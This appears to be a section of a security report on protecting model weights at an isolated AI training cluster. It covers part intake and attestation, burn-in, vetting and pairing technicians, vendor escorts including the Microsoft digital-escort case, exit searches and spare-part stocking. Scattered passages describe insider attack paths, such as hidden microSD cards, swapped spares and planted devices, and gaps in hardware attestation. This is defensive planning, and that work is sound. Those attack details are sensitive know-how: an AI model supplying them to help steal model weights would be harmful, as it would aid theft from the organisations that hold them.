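In practice, the configuration control in SR-11(2) would mean recording the components, firmware and settings of a part before it goes out for repair and comparing them when it returns. NIST's discussion of SR-10 also covers inspection of components that have left the organisation's control. The March draft omits SR-11(2) and has no separate rules for refurbished parts. The safest policy is to treat a repaired part as a new one from an unknown source, even if it left the same site a month earlier.

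### From the loading dock to the test bench

Intake should start in a building outside the Red Zone. The vendor packs the part in a carton with numbered seals and sends the seal and serial numbers separately, so that someone who intercepts the carton can't simply print matching paperwork. Two people check the seals on arrival. An intact seal is weak evidence that nobody opened the carton, as the NSA's repackaging shows, but a broken seal is a good reason to reject the part.

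Staff then compare the serial number on the label with the one stored in the part and the one on the vendor's list. They also check the number against the site's record of parts it has returned and no longer trusts. For a used part, they ask the vendor where it has been and what work has been done on it. The Seagate case is a good reason to read every usage log on a drive, including the obscure ones.

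The next step is physical inspection, for which Thiergart and colleagues suggest X-rays, analysis of materials and electrical tests. An inspector can weigh, photograph and X-ray a spare, then compare the results with a reference part from the original delivery. This works best for finding fairly large additions to a circuit board and works badly for finding changes inside a chip. Vendors sometimes switch to a different component for innocent reasons, so the site needs an up-to-date parts list from the vendor to avoid rejecting good spares.

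Next, a technician rewrites the firmware from a copy whose signature the site has already checked. As with outgoing parts, an external programmer is safer than the part's own update command. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that these GPUs start only firmware signed by NVIDIA. Rewriting is still useful because an attacker could have installed an old signed version with a known weakness, and because many other parts have weaker protection.

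The trusted copy also has to be recent enough. NVIDIA doesn't support downgrading a Hopper server board from firmware package 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier, according to its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*. If the site has approved only an older package, it may be unable to use a spare that arrives with newer firmware until its reviewers have checked that firmware. The site could avoid this delay by specifying the firmware version in its order.

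### How attestation works

To attest a part, the site's verification software sends it a new random number, which is 32 bytes long for an NVIDIA GPU. The part replies with

signed report = sign(device's private key, measurements + random number).

The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old report from a healthy part. The software checks the signature, confirms that the device's certificate leads back to the manufacturer, and compares the measurements with reference values.

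A measurement is often a hash, a short number that changes if even one bit of the original data changes. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the measurements for the ConnectX-8 network card, including these:

| Measurement | What a mismatch could mean |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the firmware | Someone altered the firmware |
| Hashes of NVIDIA's and the server maker's settings | The card has different settings |
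| Firmware and security version numbers | The card has an older, weaker version |
| Status of debugging permissions | Someone has unlocked debugging functions |
| Hash of the hardware configuration | The card is set up as a different model or variant |

Some values are unique to each card, so NVIDIA leaves them out of the reference file. The site could record these at intake and look for changes later.

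Nearly everything in this process depends on trusting NVIDIA. Each GPU has an identity key fused into the chip. ConnectX-8 cards leave the factory with a certificate in write-protected memory and generate further certificates each time they start. NVIDIA also signs the reference files. If someone stole its signing keys or forced the company to cooperate, altered firmware could pass every check.

NVIDIA lets customers store their own certificates on the ConnectX-8 alongside the factory one. A site that adds a certificate after a card passes inspection can later confirm that nobody swapped the card between the intake building and the rack.

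### Attestation without an internet connection

NVIDIA normally handles attestation through three online services. One verifies reports, another supplies reference values, and the third checks whether NVIDIA has revoked a certificate, for example because a key has leaked. An isolated site needs local copies of the data these services use.

Reference values are fairly easy to bring in, since they change only when the firmware or driver does. Staff can download the signed files and NVIDIA's root certificates on a connected computer, check the signatures and carry the files inside. NVIDIA publishes the reference files for ConnectX-7 cards next to the firmware, so the site can download them together.

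Revocation data goes out of date without warning. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes a live service that gives the current status of a device's certificate. NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* lets customers store the answers for a set time. But if the site updates its copy every week, a part whose certificate NVIDIA revoked yesterday could pass for six more days. The reference files need an age limit too, and NVIDIA's download service doesn't specify one, according to notes on a wiki run by the IETF, an internet standards body.

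For sites without internet access, NVIDIA offers Trust Outpost, a local system that stores reference values and revocation data. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to use it, according to the company's *Customer-Managed Attestation*. The site should arrange this agreement before it opens, and test that the system rejects expired data. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* includes such a test.

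Spares are simpler to check. A new part has never had access to the weights, so the site can attest it in the intake building through NVIDIA's live services without exposing any secrets. The site then repeats the check offline once the part is inside. Checks on parts already in the racks still depend on the local copy, which needs regular updates.

### Which parts support it

In May, the software company Red Hat (2026) listed NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs as supporting attestation and said the newer Rubin GPUs would follow. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* now includes all three. For networking, NVIDIA lists the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 cards, the BlueField-3 and the NVLink 6 switch chip.

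These networking products use SPDM, an industry protocol that other manufacturers can also build into their hardware. Some data-centre drives support it, but buyers have to check each model. Memory modules, transceivers and power supplies generally can't attest, so the site has to inspect them physically and, where possible, read their firmware directly.

### When a part fails attestation

An attestation failure can come from an unsupported driver or a GPU running in developer mode, as well as from tampering. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends replacing the device if its measurements still don't match in normal mode with supported software, or if NVIDIA has revoked its certificate.

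Refurbished Hopper GPUs are especially likely to cause false alarms, because some will have had the permanent memory repair that changes their measurements. NVIDIA says that drivers from version r550.127.05 onwards recognise the repair, so the site should update the driver and run the test again. If staff got used to accepting failed tests because the GPU had probably been repaired, they could also accept one that an attacker had tampered with.

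### Burn-in and random assignment

A part that passes attestation goes into a test server on a quarantined network with no model weights and no connection to the cluster. Staff run it at full load and watch for faults and unexpected network traffic. This burn-in also catches parts that would have failed in their first days of use. The short training test that Meta uses to find silent data corruption would also be useful here.

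If burn-in lasts three days, an average of 21 accelerators will be under test at any time. The site would need three eight-GPU servers to test them, or eight servers at the highest replacement estimate. However, passing burn-in is only weak evidence that a part has not been tampered with, because a careful attacker could alter it to stay inactive for weeks.

Finally, the site stores the part and later assigns it to a server at random. With 100 interchangeable spares in storage, a part that an attacker prepared for one broken server has a 1% chance of being installed in that server. Random assignment also separates altered parts that need to work together. Two accelerators placed at random among 100,000 would have about a 1 in 14,000 chance of sharing an eight-GPU server.

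It gives less protection when the attacker doesn't care which server receives the part. In a large training run, any server may hold a piece of the model. Key servers and the equipment that controls traffic across the boundary are more attractive targets, so the site should reserve parts from the original delivery for them.

The whole process would need perhaps eight extra staff. This assumes that each accelerator, server board or switch takes three working hours and each smaller part takes half an hour, for a total of about 29 hours a day. Burn-in takes three days, so the site has to make urgent repairs with parts that have already passed.

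### What the checks can miss

A GPU can measure its firmware and its own settings for attestation, but a small circuit soldered to the board next to it needn't change either, so the GPU would still produce a valid report. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that hardware vendors give customers ways to detect any meaningful modification during shipping, which is too broad a claim if it rests on attestation.

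Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial threat models for these protections exclude physical attacks. They add that Blackwell relies on the server's ordinary processor for some of its memory isolation and code checks, so a genuine GPU in an altered server isn't fully protected. Academic researchers have shown that attackers with physical access can defeat the protections of some commercial confidential-computing systems.

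Independent checking is also difficult. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's confidential computing, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and hard to inspect. In a workshop report released in September, NIST (2026) recommended hardware components that buyers can verify and procurement rules that encourage them. An operator buying 100,000 accelerators could ask for board designs and X-ray reference images in its contract.

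An altered part that gets past the checks must still get the weights out of the site to steal them. The SL5 draft limits outgoing network traffic, calls for radio shielding around Red Zones and bans wireless devices. The part could still collect data, report a fault and be shipped out with other returned parts, unless the site keeps or destroys parts with enough storage to carry the data. These measures would not stop a part designed to sabotage the training run.

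## Controlling technicians and vendor staff

Whoever installs a new part usually works within reach of servers that hold pieces of the model. A site can vet its own repair staff thoroughly and let them work unescorted. It can also escort vendor technicians, or keep the vendor's experts outside and have site staff follow their instructions.

NPSA, the UK government's authority on protective security, warns that recruiting insiders has become an attractive way for hostile actors to get into data centres. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) cites a survey in which more than half of data-centre professionals named human threats, from inside or outside, as the biggest risk to their infrastructure. It also reports that data-centre owners have largely set their own security requirements, so an operator would have to write many of the rules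 for technicians and vendor staff itself.

### What the public rules require

Control MA-5 in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue requires an organisation to keep a list of authorised maintenance staff and to confirm that anyone working without an escort has the necessary access rights. The organisation must also name supervisors for everyone else, and these supervisors need both access rights and technical competence. The current text is in *Maintenance (MA)*, a page from FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies.

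An addition to the control, MA-5(1), sets two conditions for technicians who lack a clearance:

- A fully cleared and technically qualified member of staff escorts and supervises them.
- Before they start, staff clear all memory that needs power and remove or disconnect all storage that doesn't.

Staff can easily meet the second condition for a single server by switching it off, waiting for the data in its memory to fade and taking out the drives. But the servers around it are still training the model, and staff can't clear the data from a whole hall for one visitor. If equipment can't be cleared, the organisation has to choose and apply alternative controls. FedRAMP's Class C baseline requires only the escort.

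The rules for classified systems are stricter. Maintenance staff must be US citizens cleared for the most secret information on the system and for every special compartment it contains. Cleared foreign nationals may work only on systems that allied governments own, alone or jointly with the United States. Cleaners and building engineers who work near a system without an escort also need authorisation. Little is public about how individual classified sites apply these rules day to day.

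NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* allows temporary credentials for vendor staff who arrive with little or no notice. A site that issued them would be trusting a stranger when its own staff were most anxious to get a machine working again.

### The SL5 draft's personnel tiers

Thiergart and colleagues assign every job one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access at SenL-1 to custody of the model weights at SenL-5. Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times, a rule known as two-person integrity. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff, needs a continuous SenL-5 escort. To work unescorted, a technician who replaces power supplies in a Red Zone would therefore need the same clearance as a custodian of the weights.

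Candidates at every level fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the disclosure form for US government clearances. The company checks their answers against sources a private firm can legally use. At the top two levels, it also interviews the candidate and their references. Staff at SenL-5 repeat the screening every 13 months, accept intensive monitoring and agree to restrictions on what they do after leaving. These requirements will deter some good technicians.

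Thiergart and colleagues describe the scheme as the closest a private company can feasibly get to a government clearance. They say it is an open question whether private vetting is sufficient, and suggest that companies may need classified contracts, information from the government or new laws. A company can't search intelligence files, and a state can supply its agent with a clean history. Government help would reduce the risk but not remove it, because governments have cleared people who later became spies.

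A hostile technician who gets through vetting could report a healthy drive as faulty to have it removed from the racks, swap an inspected spare for an altered one, or attach a small device to a server and collect it on the next visit. They also know which checks the site skips when it is busy.

### The cost of working in pairs

The two-person rule makes all of this harder, and the earlier estimate of 114 working hours a day gives its cost. About 62 of those hours go on replacing accelerators, server boards and switches, which already takes two technicians. The other 52 go on short jobs that one person could do alone. A second person for those jobs means

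52 / 6 × 365 / 220 ≈ 14 more technicians,

which raises the total from 32 to 46. In the low case it rises from ten to 14, and in the high case from 84 to 122.

Short visits account for nearly all the increase. If each replacement came with ten other visits instead of two, the rule would add 58 people to a team of 76. A site can therefore save more vetted staff by cutting needless reseating than by speeding up accelerator replacements.

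The 14 extra technicians would cost $2.8 million a year, assuming $200,000 each, which is less than 0.1% of the price of a $5 billion cluster. Finding and vetting them would be harder than paying them, and each one is another person an attacker could recruit. If each technician had a one in 1,000 chance of being recruited in any year, there would be about a 21% chance of an attacker recruiting at least one member of a 46-person team within five years.

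A lone recruit then has to deceive a colleague who knows the work, but two recruits working together don't, so NIST advises organisations to consider rotating the people who share these duties. If the site drew pairs at random from all 46 technicians for each shift, two recruits would work together in about five of their 220 shifts a year. If they could arrange to be permanent partners, they would work together in all 220. The site should also assign jobs at random, so that two recruits who are paired can't choose which server they work on.

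The two technicians also need to see each other's work. If one is tracing a cable behind the rack while the other has a server open at the front, the site is nominally following the two-person rule, but neither technician can check what the other is doing.

### Waiting for people to pass vetting

A site can't replace a vetted technician quickly. Suppose 20% of the 46 technicians leave each year and vetting takes six months. The site then needs about nine recruits a year, with four or five in vetting at any time. If it starts recruiting only after someone resigns, it will always be about 10% short of staff. If vetting takes a year, the shortage doubles.

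The solution is to recruit replacements before staff leave and to vet the first team before the cluster opens. Thiergart and colleagues allow provisional access during vetting, with extra controls. New recruits could spend the vetting period in the intake building or on a test cluster that holds no secrets, where they would learn the hardware and supervisors could get to know them.

Repeat screening adds a steady workload. With 46 people on a 13-month cycle, the site would complete about 42 rescreenings a year.

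Sudden peaks in repair work are harder to plan for. The firmware bug in the earlier example disabled 221 extra drives a day for a week. If each drive took two people an hour, the extra work would come to 442 person-hours a day, on top of the normal 167 under the two-person rule. The site couldn't vet temporary workers in time, so it would have to bring them in under escort or leave some servers switched off until the regular team caught up.

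### Escorts save no vetted staff

Suppose the vendor insists on sending its own people to replace accelerators, boards and switches. That makes about eight jobs a day with two visitors each, or roughly 5,700 individual visits a year. If every visitor has an escort, the escorts work exactly as many hours as the visitors:

62 / 6 × 365 / 220 ≈ 17 escorts.

Those 17 people could have done the repairs themselves if they had the training and the vendor allowed it. The table compares the options at the central estimate.

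| Who does the repairs | Site technicians | Escorts | Vetted staff in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site staff, working alone on short jobs | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Site staff, always in pairs | 46 | 0 | 46 |
| Vendor staff on large jobs, site staff in pairs on the rest | 29 | 17 | 46 |
| Vendor staff on every job, with two site staff always present | 0 | 46 | 46 |

The last row follows a strict reading of the SL5 draft. With one visitor and one escort in the room, only one authorised person is present, so the site has to send a second. Under that reading, the site needs 46 vetted people whether its own staff or the vendor's do the repairs.

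These figures exclude the time spent getting in and out. An extra hour at the gate for each visitor would require four more escorts. The site also needs enough escorts on duty at night, or a vendor engineer who arrives within four hours will have to wait until morning.

An escort should prevent the crudest attacks, such as walking over to another rack or pocketing a drive. To prevent subtler attacks, the escort has to understand the work, and a recent case in US defence computing suggests that many escorts don't.

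### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025 the US news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents. To satisfy this rule, Microsoft used "digital escorts", US citizens with security clearances who acted as go-betweens.

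An engineer in China took on a support request and met an escort on a video call. The engineer briefly described the job, such as installing an update or changing a firewall, and sent the commands, which the escort pasted into the government system. Some escorts were former military personnel with little coding experience. One contractor advertised the job starting at $18 an hour. The main requirement was a clearance, and technical skills were "nice to have".

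A current escort told ProPublica that escorts had to trust the engineers not to act maliciously because "we really can't tell". Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, agreed that an escort would not notice if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something harmful. He thought the escort's role was to provide a recording and a witness, and that an engineer could disrupt only a limited number of systems.

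Microsoft replied that its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts received specific training, and that it checked requests for safety through an internal review called Lockbox. It also cited automated code reviews. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the system, said that audit logs and other safeguards kept the risk minimal.

The escort who spoke to ProPublica said the work was too varied for escorts to learn enough about every system. Lack of time doesn't seem to explain their difficulties, because the contractor's team of about 50 handled hundreds of interactions a month with the China-based engineers, or between four and 20 per escort. Cost also shaped the arrangement from the start. According to Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who negotiated with federal officials, the Defense Department suggested hiring US citizens to maintain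 the systems directly, but the company considered this too expensive.

Within days of the first report, Microsoft said it would stop using China-based engineers for this work, according to Nextgov's *Microsoft ends use of China-based engineers to patch DOD systems* (2025). In August, ProPublica reported that the Pentagon had sent Microsoft a letter of concern about a "breach of trust" and opened an investigation into whether the engineers had harmed national security. The Pentagon also ordered an outside audit, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon terminates use of China-based engineers to support cloud systems* says would include the code that Chinese nationals submitted.

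Microsoft maintained that it had told the government about the arrangement. ProPublica obtained the security plan that the company submitted in February 2025. The plan stated that a screened operator would escort "non-screened personnel", but not that those personnel included foreign engineers. The Pentagon had accepted the plan. An isolated site could make the same mistake if it approved a vendor's "escorted access" without asking who would escort whom.

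In September the Pentagon tightened its rules. ProPublica reports that escorts must now be qualified in the technology they give access to, and that logs must identify both the escort and the person escorted and record the commands run and settings changed. In December, ProPublica later reported, a new law ordered the defence secretary to bar people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the department's cloud systems. The Pentagon gave no update on its investigation or the audit.

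The systems held sensitive information just below the classified level, although DefenseScoop describes the networks as classified. Nobody has publicly shown that an escorted engineer attacked a system, and it would be hard to know if one had. The case is therefore evidence of a weak control rather than of a successful theft. The evidence is still strong, because accounts from escorts and former managers and the Pentagon's new rules all indicate that the escorts lacked the same skill.

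### The same gap beside an open server

A vendor engineer replacing an accelerator may have to connect a laptop, start a diagnostic program and update the firmware. An untrained escort can't tell a genuine update from an old version with a known weakness, or a normal service cable from one with a chip hidden in the plug. The engineer also often works with their hands deep in the chassis, and their back may block the escort's view.

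An escort supervising physical work has, in some ways, less information than one supervising work on a computer. A computer can log every command for investigators to replay later, but the log doesn't record which connector an engineer touched. A camera above the bench helps only if someone who understands the repair watches the recording.

On the other hand, hardware repair is much less varied than cloud support. A site that replaces seven accelerators a day will do the same job about 2,500 times a year, so an escort can learn it thoroughly. For each type of repair, the site can write a work order with photographs of the parts, screws and ports that the engineer should touch. The escort stops the work if the engineer does anything else, without having to judge whether it is dangerous.

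NIST requires escorts to be technically qualified, and the best-qualified are people who can do the repair themselves. A site with such people should need escorted vendor visits mainly when the warranty requires them or when only the vendor understands an unusual fault. A site that pays escorts much less than technicians is likely to end up with escorts who, like Microsoft's, lack the technical skill to supervise the work.

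If the vendor agreed to provide resident engineers, the site could vet them like its own staff. Thiergart and colleagues already assign sensitivity levels to outside hardware developers, so there is precedent for vetting a vendor's employees. The engineers would still answer to an outside employer, and the contract would have to address that.

### Keeping the vendor's expert outside

The third arrangement also has a precedent in the Microsoft case. The Pentagon's IT agency told ProPublica that escorted experts had no hands-on access to its systems and only advised the authorised administrators who did the work. Digital escorting was meant to keep outsiders out, but it failed as a safeguard because the people with access often followed instructions they didn't understand.

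An isolated site could avoid this with a slower exchange:

1. A site technician sends the vendor the approved fault record.
2. The vendor's expert writes out the next steps, with a reason and an expected result for each.
3. A qualified person inside reviews the steps and rejects any that run unapproved software, weaken a security setting or ask for data beyond the approved record.
4. Two site technicians carry out the steps, and the results go back through the same review.

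NIST's rules for remote maintenance (MA-4) also call for approval, strong authentication, records and a confirmed end to each session. They are written for network connections, which an isolated site wouldn't allow. In August 2025 the Pentagon said foreign engineers working under escort would have only a "view-only" role. Even view-only access would be too risky here, because a live view of a screen sends data out of the site. A telephone in a room outside the Red Zone is slower but safer.

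This arrangement needs fewer people than escorting. If one large job in ten needs outside advice and so takes twice as long, that adds about six working hours a day, or two technicians. If half of the large jobs took twice as long, the site would need nine more technicians, still far fewer than the 17 escorts. However, the site has to train its own staff on every machine and get the vendor to agree that they can do the work without the site losing support.

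A hostile expert on the telephone can't plant a device or steal a drive, but can try to persuade a technician to turn off a protection, replace a healthy part or describe more than necessary. An expert who handles every call will also slowly learn how the cluster is built and where it is weak. The site can limit the risk of harmful instructions by trying unusual ones first on a test cluster outside the boundary, and by sometimes asking a second vendor engineer whether the advice is sensible.

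### Laptops, test equipment and phones

NIST warns that maintenance tools can carry malicious code into a facility, whether or not the person bringing them knows. Under control MA-3, the organisation approves and monitors tools, inspects them for unauthorised changes and checks diagnostic media for malicious code before use. Before a tool leaves, staff must confirm that it holds none of the organisation's data, or wipe or destroy it, unless a designated official grants an exemption.

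The simplest way to meet these rules is for nobody, including vendor engineers, to bring tools in or take them out. As with the pumps and compressors for coolant, the site can buy its own laptops, cables and test equipment, inspect them once and keep them inside. myctrl.tools' *MA-3(3) Prevent Unauthorized Removal* contains similar advice for supply chains, that tools admitted to a system should remain the property of the system's owner.

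Another part of MA-3 calls for tools to have the latest software updates, which is awkward for an isolated site because each update is another import. A two-year-old laptop that has never left the building may be safer than a newly updated one, provided that it connects only to servers with their drives removed.

Phones and smartwatches should stay in lockers outside the Red Zone, where the SL5 draft allows no wireless devices. Apart from their radios, phones are a risk because some can store a terabyte, enough for the compressed version of the two-trillion-parameter model described earlier, and because their cameras can photograph labels and screens. A technician who needs photographs for a repair record can use a camera that belongs to the site and never leaves it.

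### Searches on the way out

Under the SL5 draft, everyone enters and leaves a Red Zone through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that lets people through only after their identity is checked. The mantrap is a natural place to search people.

A search can reliably find a server drive, but even a thorough one could miss a microSD card hidden in clothing. The card is the size of a fingernail and can hold a terabyte, so the site should also make it hard to copy data onto one. At an illustrative 100 megabytes a second, copying a terabyte takes about 2.8 hours, longer than a short repair. An insider could leave the card in place and come back for it, so technicians should block unused ports, and software should list the devices attached to each server after every repair.

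Searches also take time. If about 28 people are on shift each day and each leaves three times, the site would conduct around 30,000 searches a year. If lockers and searches took each person half an hour a shift, the site would need another four technicians to do the same work. Overalls without pockets would make searches faster, and a canteen and rest area inside the searched boundary would make fewer of them necessary.

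### Moving repairs away from live equipment

A site can rely less on escorts by taking broken machines out of the hall. Two vetted technicians remove the drives, pull the server or tray from its rack and wheel it to a workshop with no network connection to the cluster. Someone else can then open it with no working server in reach. The workshop also makes it practical to clear the equipment of data before the repair, as MA-5(1) requires. NIST also advises that some critical systems may need repair in trusted facilities, because work done where a machine is installed may be less rigorous.

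If two of the eight working hours for a large job have to happen at the rack and six can move to the workshop, 47 of the site's 114 daily repair hours move out of the hall. Most of the remaining work is short, such as reseating cards and cleaning fibre connectors. Much of it has to happen at the rack, although robots may eventually do some of it.

Vendor engineers could also work in the workshop with lighter supervision. The SL5 draft's escort rule applies only to Red Zones, and areas with no network path to protected information count as Black Zones. If one escort watched each pair of visitors, the site would need six or seven escorts, plus four technicians to move the machines. The same repairs in the hall would require 17 escorts.

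However, the machine's firmware chips may still contain secrets, so it is debatable whether such a workshop qualifies as a Black Zone. Before a visitor touches the machine, the site should change any password or key that the machine could have stored. When the machine returns, it needs the same checks as a new part, since a visitor has had it open for hours.

### When nothing ever happens

In the arrangement with 17 escorts, the escorts would together spend about 23,000 hours a year watching repairs. If a real attack came once every five years, they would watch roughly 114,000 hours of honest work for each attack, and their attention would drift. Familiarity weakens vigilance further, because after 50 visits an escort knows the engineer's name and feels rude asking to see inside their bag.

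Real suspicious events are rare, so the site can stage some to measure how often staff detect them. A tester might hide a dummy memory card in a pocket, bring a spare with the wrong serial number or ask a vendor engineer to touch a port that isn't on the work order. Five staged events a week would give 260 results a year, enough to measure a 95% detection rate to within about three percentage points. Staff would also know that anything odd they see could be a test, which gives them a reason to report it without accusing anyone.

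Escorts who regularly do repairs themselves will stay alert for longer and keep the skills the job requires. Software should handle the dullest checks. NIST's MA-2 already requires the organisation to confirm after each repair that its security controls still work. A program can compare the server's parts, firmware and settings with the work order as thoroughly on the seven-thousandth repair as on the first.

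## Reducing the number of crossings

Checking parts and people well is easier when fewer of them cross the boundary. A site can store enough spares to go months without a delivery, repair broken parts itself, leave failed hardware in the racks, or use robots for routine jobs.

### Sizing a stock of spares

With a store of spares, the site receives one guarded delivery every few months and has weeks to inspect it, instead of receiving about 20 parts a day, many of them urgent. The store doesn't reduce the total number of parts that come in.

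Suppose technicians use λ spares of one type a day and the site wants to last T days without a delivery. If failures are independent, the expected use is λT and its standard deviation is √(λT). A stock that lasts in 99% of such periods is

S = λT + 2.33 × √(λT).

At the central estimate of seven replacements a day, a 90-day stock is 630 + 2.33 × √630 ≈ 690 accelerators. The table uses the central and high replacement rates estimated earlier.

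| Spares needed | 30 days: central, high | 90 days: central, high | One year: central, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 240, 640 | 690, 1,830 | 2,670, 7,240 |
| Drives | 150, 460 | 420, 1,330 | 1,620, 5,240 |
| Transceivers and cables | 200, 380 | 560, 1,080 | 2,150, 4,240 |

Uncertainty about the failure rate adds more than 1,100 accelerators to the 90-day stock, while protection against bad luck adds only 60. A new site should therefore stock for the high rate and let the store run down once it has a year of its own records. At $30,000 each, 690 accelerators cost $21 million (0.4% of the price of a $5 billion cluster) and 1,830 cost $55 million. If technicians can swap only whole trays of four, the site has to store 690 trays, which hold at least $83 million of accelerators.

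A 90-day stock may be too small for some parts. *Hyrax* (Lyu, You et al., 2023), a study of server repairs in Microsoft's Azure cloud, reports a median repair time of three days and a 99th percentile of 190 days. How long the slowest repairs take depends partly on whether components are available. A 190-day stock would be about 1,400 accelerators.

On-site spares matter even more in rack-scale systems, where one missing accelerator can idle the other 71 in its rack. If security checks delayed each replacement by four weeks and the site had no spares, about 196 accelerators would be missing at any time. They would affect 13% of the racks if they were scattered at random.

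### When a bad batch empties the store

The formula fails when many parts break for the same reason. In the earlier example, a firmware bug disabled 221 extra drives a day for a week. The 90-day stock of 420 drives would run out in two days, and by the end of the week the site would be short more than 1,100 drives. Stocking more drives of the same model might not help, because they could have the same bug.

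Lyu and colleagues found about a dozen "class failures" in three years. In each, a manufacturing problem led to the recall of many similar components. The recalls covered several models of power supply, memory module and processor, and one model of solid-state drive. The recalls caused only about 5% of repair tickets but often affected a large share of the servers in one cluster.

Stocking enough spare accelerators to cover a 5% recall would cost another $150 million. For such rare events, a guarded emergency delivery, agreed with the vendor in advance, makes more sense. For drives and memory modules, the site can also keep spares from a second manufacturer. Until a failed cache drive is replaced, its server can read data more slowly from shared storage.

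### Repairing accelerators without the vendor

The United States bans the export of NVIDIA's A100 and H100 to China, so NVIDIA can't legally repair them there, and local companies do it instead. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, describes around a dozen of these companies. One in Shenzhen said it repaired up to 500 NVIDIA AI chips a month and had a test room for 256 servers. Another said it could repair up to 200 a month. The larger company's 500 a month is about 16 a day, more than twice what a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would need at the central estimate.

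These are the companies' own figures, from people who declined to be named, and they don't include a success rate. NVIDIA told Reuters that using restricted products without its approved support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". The trade's existence suggests this claim is too strong, at least for some faults.

The companies' services include software testing, fan repair, diagnosis and repair of circuit boards and GPU memory, and replacement of broken parts. Whether an isolated site could fix a fault itself depends on where the fault is.

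| Fault | What the repair requires | Possible without the maker's equipment? |
|---|---|---|
| Fan, cable, drive, power supply or ordinary memory module | A spare and hand tools | Yes |
| Damaged firmware | A programmer and a signed copy of the firmware | Yes, if the vendor supplies the copy |
| Failed component on the circuit board | Soldering equipment, X-rays and preferably circuit diagrams | Often |
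| Bad row or channel in HBM | The vendor's software | Yes, with that software, while the chip has spare capacity |
| Dead HBM stack or processor | Chip-packaging equipment | No |

The last row is a serious limit, because an ordinary electronics workshop can't remove an HBM stack from the processor and attach a new one. Reuters doesn't say whether the Chinese companies' memory repairs include this. Delta's operators replaced H100s because of memory faults, but they replaced A100s because the cards would no longer start, and a repairable fault on the circuit board could have caused that. A workshop's success rate could therefore vary a lot between generations of accelerators.

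The success rate doesn't have to be high for the workshop to pay. The larger Shenzhen company charges the equivalent of $1,400 to $2,800 per GPU. At the upper price, a site would break even if

2,800 / 30,000 ≈ 9%

of attempts saved an accelerator. If vetted staff and secure premises made each attempt five times as expensive, nearly half would have to succeed.

Recovering healthy parts could save far more. If a workshop could exchange single accelerators, the site would not have to keep whole trays of four, and the yearly cost would fall from 6.1% of the cluster's price to 1.5%. For a $5 billion cluster, that would save about $230 million a year. If the smallest board the workshop could exchange held two accelerators, the saving would be about $150 million a year.

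If each attempted repair took eight working hours, the workshop would need about 15 more specialists. It would also need small components such as capacitors, but one delivery could last for months. A supplier of generic components needn't know where they will be used.

The workshop also creates risks. Opening the hardware may void the vendor's support. An insider working there would also have soldering tools and a good reason to alter a circuit board, so different staff should test the repaired part. They can use the same intake checks as for a new one.

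### Leaving small faults in place

Failing in place means switching off a broken part and leaving it installed. Lyu and colleagues built Hyrax, a system that does this for memory modules, solid-state drives and fans in ordinary cloud servers. Hyrax disables the faulty part, tests the server and returns it to work with slightly less capacity. It never disables more than two parts of one type in the same server.

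In simulations of 66 Azure clusters over six years, Hyrax cut repairs by 50% to 60% without reducing the capacity available to customers. It halved replacements of solid-state drives and cut memory replacements by 75%. The same reductions at a training site would avoid about 2.5 replacements a day, mostly of drives. When the study appeared, Microsoft had run Hyrax on some of its clusters for only a few months. Hyrax also offers little protection from bad batches, since it would have been effective against only one of the dozen or so class failures.

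Azure can assign a server with a dead part to small customers, who won't notice the missing capacity. A training job, however, gives each server the same amount of work, so technicians can leave a dead part in place only if the job can run without it. The job may be able to run without a cache drive, but it usually needs every accelerator.

### Leaving dead accelerators in place

The cost of never replacing an accelerator depends on how many others stop working when it dies. If r is the annual replacement rate, n the number of accelerators that one failure disables (including the failed one), and t the time in years, the share of the cluster lost is

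1 − (1 − r)^(n × t).

At the central rate of 2.6% a year, the losses are:

| What one dead accelerator disables | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only itself | 2.6% | 5.1% | 7.6% | 10% |
| A tray of four | 10% | 19% | 27% | 34% |
| A server of eight | 19% | 34% | 47% | 57% |
| A rack of 72 | 85% | 98% | 99.7% | 99.9% |

The loss in the top row after four years would be 3.6% at the low replacement rate and 25% at the high one.

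Training software often splits each layer of a model among all the accelerators on one fast local network, and the layer can't run if one is missing. Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and NVIDIA studied this rack problem in *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025). They found that with groups of 64, a cluster's availability falls to 94% when 0.1% of its GPUs are out of service. Keeping a 32,000-GPU job at full size would take about 2,500 spare GPUs.

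Their solution lets a group with failed GPUs keep training. If two of a group's 64 GPUs fail, the software divides the layers among the other 62 and gives the group fewer training examples, so that it doesn't slow the other groups. In simulation, the job lost about 3% of its speed even with very many failures. The loss was under 1% with racks that could supply extra power to the surviving GPUs, but such racks would need a new design. The team built a prototype of the software but used a simulator for the large-scale results.

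An operator could also plan for losses by using only 64 of the 72 accelerators in each rack. This gives up 11% of the cluster from the first day, but a rack stays useful until its ninth accelerator dies. At the central rate, about 1% of racks would reach that point within two years, 10% within three and 29% within four. If technicians had to switch off a whole tray whenever one of its accelerators died, 27% of racks would drop below 64 within the first year. How well a rack can fail in place therefore depends heavily on whether a tray can run with one accelerator missing.

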